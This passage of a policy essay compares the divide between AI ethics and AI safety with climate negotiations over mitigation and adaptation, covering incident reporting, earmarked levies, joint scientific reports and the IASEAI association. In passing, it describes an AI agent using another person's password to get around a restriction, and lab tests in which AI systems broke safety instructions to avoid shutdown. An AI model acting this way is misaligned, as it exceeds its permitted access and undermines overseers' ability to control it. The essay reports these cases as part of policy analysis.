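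Incident reporting shows in detail how such an agreement could work, though it is not one of their examples. Suppose a legislature is considering a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to a public register within fifteen days. An ethics researcher supports it after learning that a hospital's AI system has been giving low priority to patients who speak poor English. A safety researcher supports it because an AI agent has used somebody else's password to get around a restriction. Nobody was harmed, but a more capable agent might do worse. Because companies have reason to keep quiet about such incidents, both researchers want reporting to be mandatory and enforced with fines, and they can agree on this without deciding whether AI could cause human extinction.

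The agreement gets harder once somebody has to define an "incident". If the law covers only actual harm to people, the register will leave out the password case, and if it covers only catastrophic risks, the register will leave out the hospital case. The wording of whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 favoured the safety camp in the second way, by focusing on catastrophic risks. The two researchers may also disagree about secrecy, because the details of the agent's trick could help criminals, while the patients need to know what happened to them. The drafters could list both types of event and let companies withhold only technical details.

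Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement may break down over a question its parties never discussed, and that it may end a conversation that would have led them to a better policy. They also noted that an agreement containing only vague principles makes the parties look united without changing anything.

Climate negotiators called for a "balance" between mitigation and adaptation finance without defining it, and later for a tripling of adaptation finance without choosing a baseline. The 2013 compromise on loss and damage worked better because both sides could keep their own view of whether it was part of adaptation, but the compromise postponed the argument about a fund.

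Stix and Maas use the history of other technologies to show that united groups have more influence on policy. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and persuaded important officials, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Biotechnologists set common standards for work on recombinant DNA at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and arguably missed a chance to influence policy. But the missile scientists and the biotechnologists already agreed on much, so these cases are better evidence of what a united group can achieve than of how to unite a divided one.

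### Shared problems instead of merged communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety. Each has a rough counterpart in the climate dispute.

| Mode of engagement | What people do | Climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try mainly to discredit the other side | Claims in 2007 and 2008 that supporters of adaptation must oppose emissions cuts |
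| Disengagement | Avoid the other side's arguments | Researchers in the 1990s who chose not to study adaptation |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Meet in the same places but keep separate agendas | Parallel headings for mitigation and adaptation in the Bali Action Plan |
| Critical bridging | Cooperate where they can and say openly where they still disagree | Research on cover crops, which both store carbon and protect soil |

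Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, especially joint work on shared problems, which they expect to bring people together over time. Two researchers can test the same system, for example, even if they disagree about which danger matters most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not try to merge the two communities or reconcile their philosophies, because that would first require sociological and anthropological research on both, which is especially scarce for AI ethics.

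The two fields' methods differ enough to be worth exchanging. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in AI ethics. Suppose researchers from both fields examined a system that recommends whether to pay welfare claims. Claimants could say which mistakes do the most damage, and monitoring might reveal that the model refers to a claimant's nationality before recommending a refusal. The researchers would still have to check whether the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its recommendation, and they might still disagree about whether a government should use such a system at all.

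Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are less keen on compartmentalized coexistence. They warn that problems involving both fields can be neglected, and that one camp may mention the other's concerns for show without changing its own work. Both dangers are real, but the climate record suggests that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh underrate this option. Adaptation gained much of what it has, including its own committee and fund, through arrangements separate from mitigation. The moral objection to adaptation faded even though experts in the two fields had not first developed a common research programme. Coexistence may be enough to calm a dispute, even if bridging produces better research.

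### A formal statement of equal priority

Governments could declare that preventing AI's present harms and preventing AI catastrophes have the same priority, as they did for adaptation and mitigation in Cancun. The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park emphasised the "particular safety risks" of the most advanced AI and also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but it did not give them equal priority. A national government could do that in its AI strategy, or member states could do it at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which holds its second session in New York in May 2027.

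Signing such a statement doesn't oblige a government to spend anything. After Cancun, governments took eleven years to set a financial goal for adaptation alone, and adaptation's share of climate finance stayed low. The Cancun language did give developing countries something to quote in later negotiations, and an AI declaration could help campaigners in the same way.

A declaration on AI would also be harder to agree on sincerely, because the camps disagree about whether one of the two dangers is real. Governments could avoid some of this trouble by making specific commitments on each danger, such as a set number of inspectors by a certain date, without saying that the two are equally likely or serious.

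### Earmarked money

The Adaptation Fund originally received a share of the proceeds from a carbon-credit scheme. A legislature could similarly fund work on AI's harms with a levy on AI sales. If companies in a country sold $50 billion of AI services a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $50 million. The law could reserve half for work on present harms and half for preventing catastrophe. A large foundation could divide its grants the same way without new legislation.

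A fixed split would directly address the most plausible form of the distraction claim, that the two camps compete for a limited budget. Neither camp's institute could win the other's share by persuading the funder that extinction risk is a myth or that bias is trivial. The camps would still argue about the split, but only when the legislature or foundation reviewed it.

An AI levy could have some of the same problems as the climate funds. Groups funded by the levy would depend on a market for their income, as the Adaptation Fund does. They would earn more as AI sales grew, which would be awkward for any that wanted a pause. Companies might also relabel ordinary software testing as safety work to claim some of the money, much as countries argue over which loans count as climate finance.

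Funders might also repeat the Global Environment Facility's mistake of paying only to address the extra harm that climate change causes. Suppose an employer was unfairly rejecting disabled applicants before it bought an AI system that rejects even more. A fund that paid only to address the harm AI had added would make campaigners prove how many rejections the software caused. It would be simpler to pay for an audit of the employer's whole hiring process.

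### A joint scientific assessment

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to give governments a common account of the evidence on AI risks. The British government said that the IPCC's reports inspired the first edition, published in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first edition covered.

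The report's authors are more mixed than its scope might suggest. Bengio, the chair, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had argued alongside Whittlestone that "near-term" and "long-term" were misleading labels. The writing group includes Kasirzadeh and Kapoor, and the senior advisers include Hinton and Narayanan. The report also covers some harms that people already suffer, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

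Bengio and his colleagues say they chose a narrower scope partly to complement the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a newer body with a wider remit. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. In its first report, published in July, the panel (2026) discussed fake sexual images that mainly harm women and children, and laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It found that many present harms fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

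| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, effects and adaptation, mitigation | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities and risks of AI, present and future |
| Authors | Large teams of scientists, assembled for each assessment | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
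| Role of governments | Approve each summary for policymakers line by line | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only | Created the panel, but do not control what it publishes |

AI experts can publish faster than the IPCC because governments don't have to approve every line of their reports. They need that speed because the evidence goes out of date quickly. But a government can ignore a report it never approved more easily than it can disown an IPCC summary that its own delegates accepted. None of these bodies tells governments which policy to choose.

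A joint assessment can also repeat the imbalance it could have corrected, as the IPCC's did in 1996 when it left out the benefits of adaptation. An AI panel could make a similar mistake by describing catastrophe in vivid scenarios and algorithmic bias in a table of error rates, or by treating harms as real only if somebody has already measured them. Scientists also can't decide how much weight to give to the worst-off people alive today, but they can separate that question from factual ones, such as how often an AI agent disobeys an instruction.

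The two AI reports now divide the work, which is easier to defend than the programme of the 2023 summit, whose organisers left most present harms to other bodies but could not guarantee that those bodies would act. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers present harms, and according to its *Preliminary Report*, its next annual report will inform the May 2027 dialogue. But ministers could read one report and ignore the other. Bengio's role in both should help keep them consistent, though some in AI ethics may object to a leading voice on catastrophic risk having so much influence over which evidence governments see.

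### Separate tracks under one institution

The climate convention has separate committees, funds and agenda items for mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage, all under one yearly conference. A legislature could create an AI agency on the same pattern. One division would deal with discrimination and harms to workers and consumers, and another with catastrophic risks. Each would have its own director and budget, but they would share a testing laboratory and the legal power to inspect companies' systems. Both camps want that power, and each division could open an investigation without having to persuade the other.

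The divisions would probably argue about where some cases belonged. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, one division might see a consumer-protection case and the other a sign that companies can't reliably control their models. Climate negotiators similarly argued for years about where loss and damage belonged. The agency could let both divisions investigate, as long as one had a clear duty to act.

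A single institution can also fail on both problems at once. At Antalya, the disagreement about fossil fuels also blocked the promises on adaptation finance, while separate decisions on adaptation survived. An AI agency would be less vulnerable to this if each division could issue rules without waiting for the other. Even then, a hostile government or a director close to industry could weaken both divisions together. Two independent agencies would reduce that risk.

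### A venue for both camps

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most developed joint venue so far. A committee under the AI researcher Stuart Russell began organising it in May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian body affiliated with it. IASEAI now has more than 2,000 members. Its council includes Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is also an affiliate.

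The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Hinton and Mitchell both spoke, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reported that the meeting ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference a year later, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. DFKI, a German AI research centre, helped organise a workshop there on working across disciplines. Participants stressed the need for international "red lines" for AI development, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*.

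The second conference also has formal proceedings, which AAAI Press handles. The proceedings may matter more than the speeches, because AI safety has had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. A young researcher who wants to combine the two subjects can now publish at a conference that both camps attend.

The association depends partly on money from one camp. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million, and the institute listed another $1.95 million in July 2026. The institute also published the 2023 pause letter, which Mitchell criticised for neglecting active harms. Her seat on the association's council suggests that people can work together after a public quarrel. A sceptic could ask whether the association would be as free to criticise its donor's priorities as anyone else's, and a large grant from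 a foundation that supports AI ethics would help answer that question.

It is too early to tell whether the association has reduced the conflict. Conference attendance is weak evidence, because people hostile to the other camp can stay away. Better evidence would be papers in the proceedings whose authors had previously published in only one of the two fields, or legal changes that both groups had asked for.

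### Reasons not to reconcile

Some people in AI ethics think the dispute is about who has the power to define danger, and that a friendlier tone would not change who holds it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that human extinction only seems a neutral subject. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but a government that concentrates on it has still chosen imagined catastrophes over other concerns. AlgorithmWatch also objects that people start by assuming artificial general intelligence might arrive and end by planning as if it will, though governments could decide whether to promote it or avoid it. Ethics researchers who joined a project built on that assumption would have conceded from the start that there was no such decision to make.

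Broad agreement can also let companies escape responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* makes this complaint about an open letter whose signatories included executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The letter called for safeguards without specifying who should pay for them, and for new institutions without specifying who should control them. The complaint is fair if agreement is the only result, but it applies less to an incident-reporting law that names the companies and sets a fine.

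Climate history partly supports this resistance. The island states first asked for an insurance pool in 1991. If they had settled for the 2010 promise of equal priority, they would have had a weaker case for the loss and damage fund that governments agreed to in 2022. But they pressed their demands inside the convention and signed compromises. Ethics researchers could similarly back a joint policy while saying publicly that they still distrust the companies and donors behind AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that careful confrontation can expose hidden assumptions about power, though they think hasty attacks confuse newcomers and drive out people with mixed or uncertain views.

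People in AI safety have a different reason for caution. If a catastrophe could be only a few years away, a coalition that spends two years negotiating a long list of demands may get its law passed too late. Allies may also settle for the parts of a bill they care about and abandon the rest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that compromise can weaken AI rules, and that they may have underestimated the value of confrontation by looking for common ground.

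California's SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but probably not because its coalition was much broader. Large companies had opposed SB 1047 and the governor had vetoed it, so its supporters had reason to ask for less regardless of their allies. Climate policy offers clearer evidence of another danger, that a dispute over one subject will block an agreement covering several. AI safety groups could reduce that risk by supporting separate bills, as Ball suggested after the veto, but a bill on catastrophic risk alone might lose the votes that unions and child-safety groups help win.
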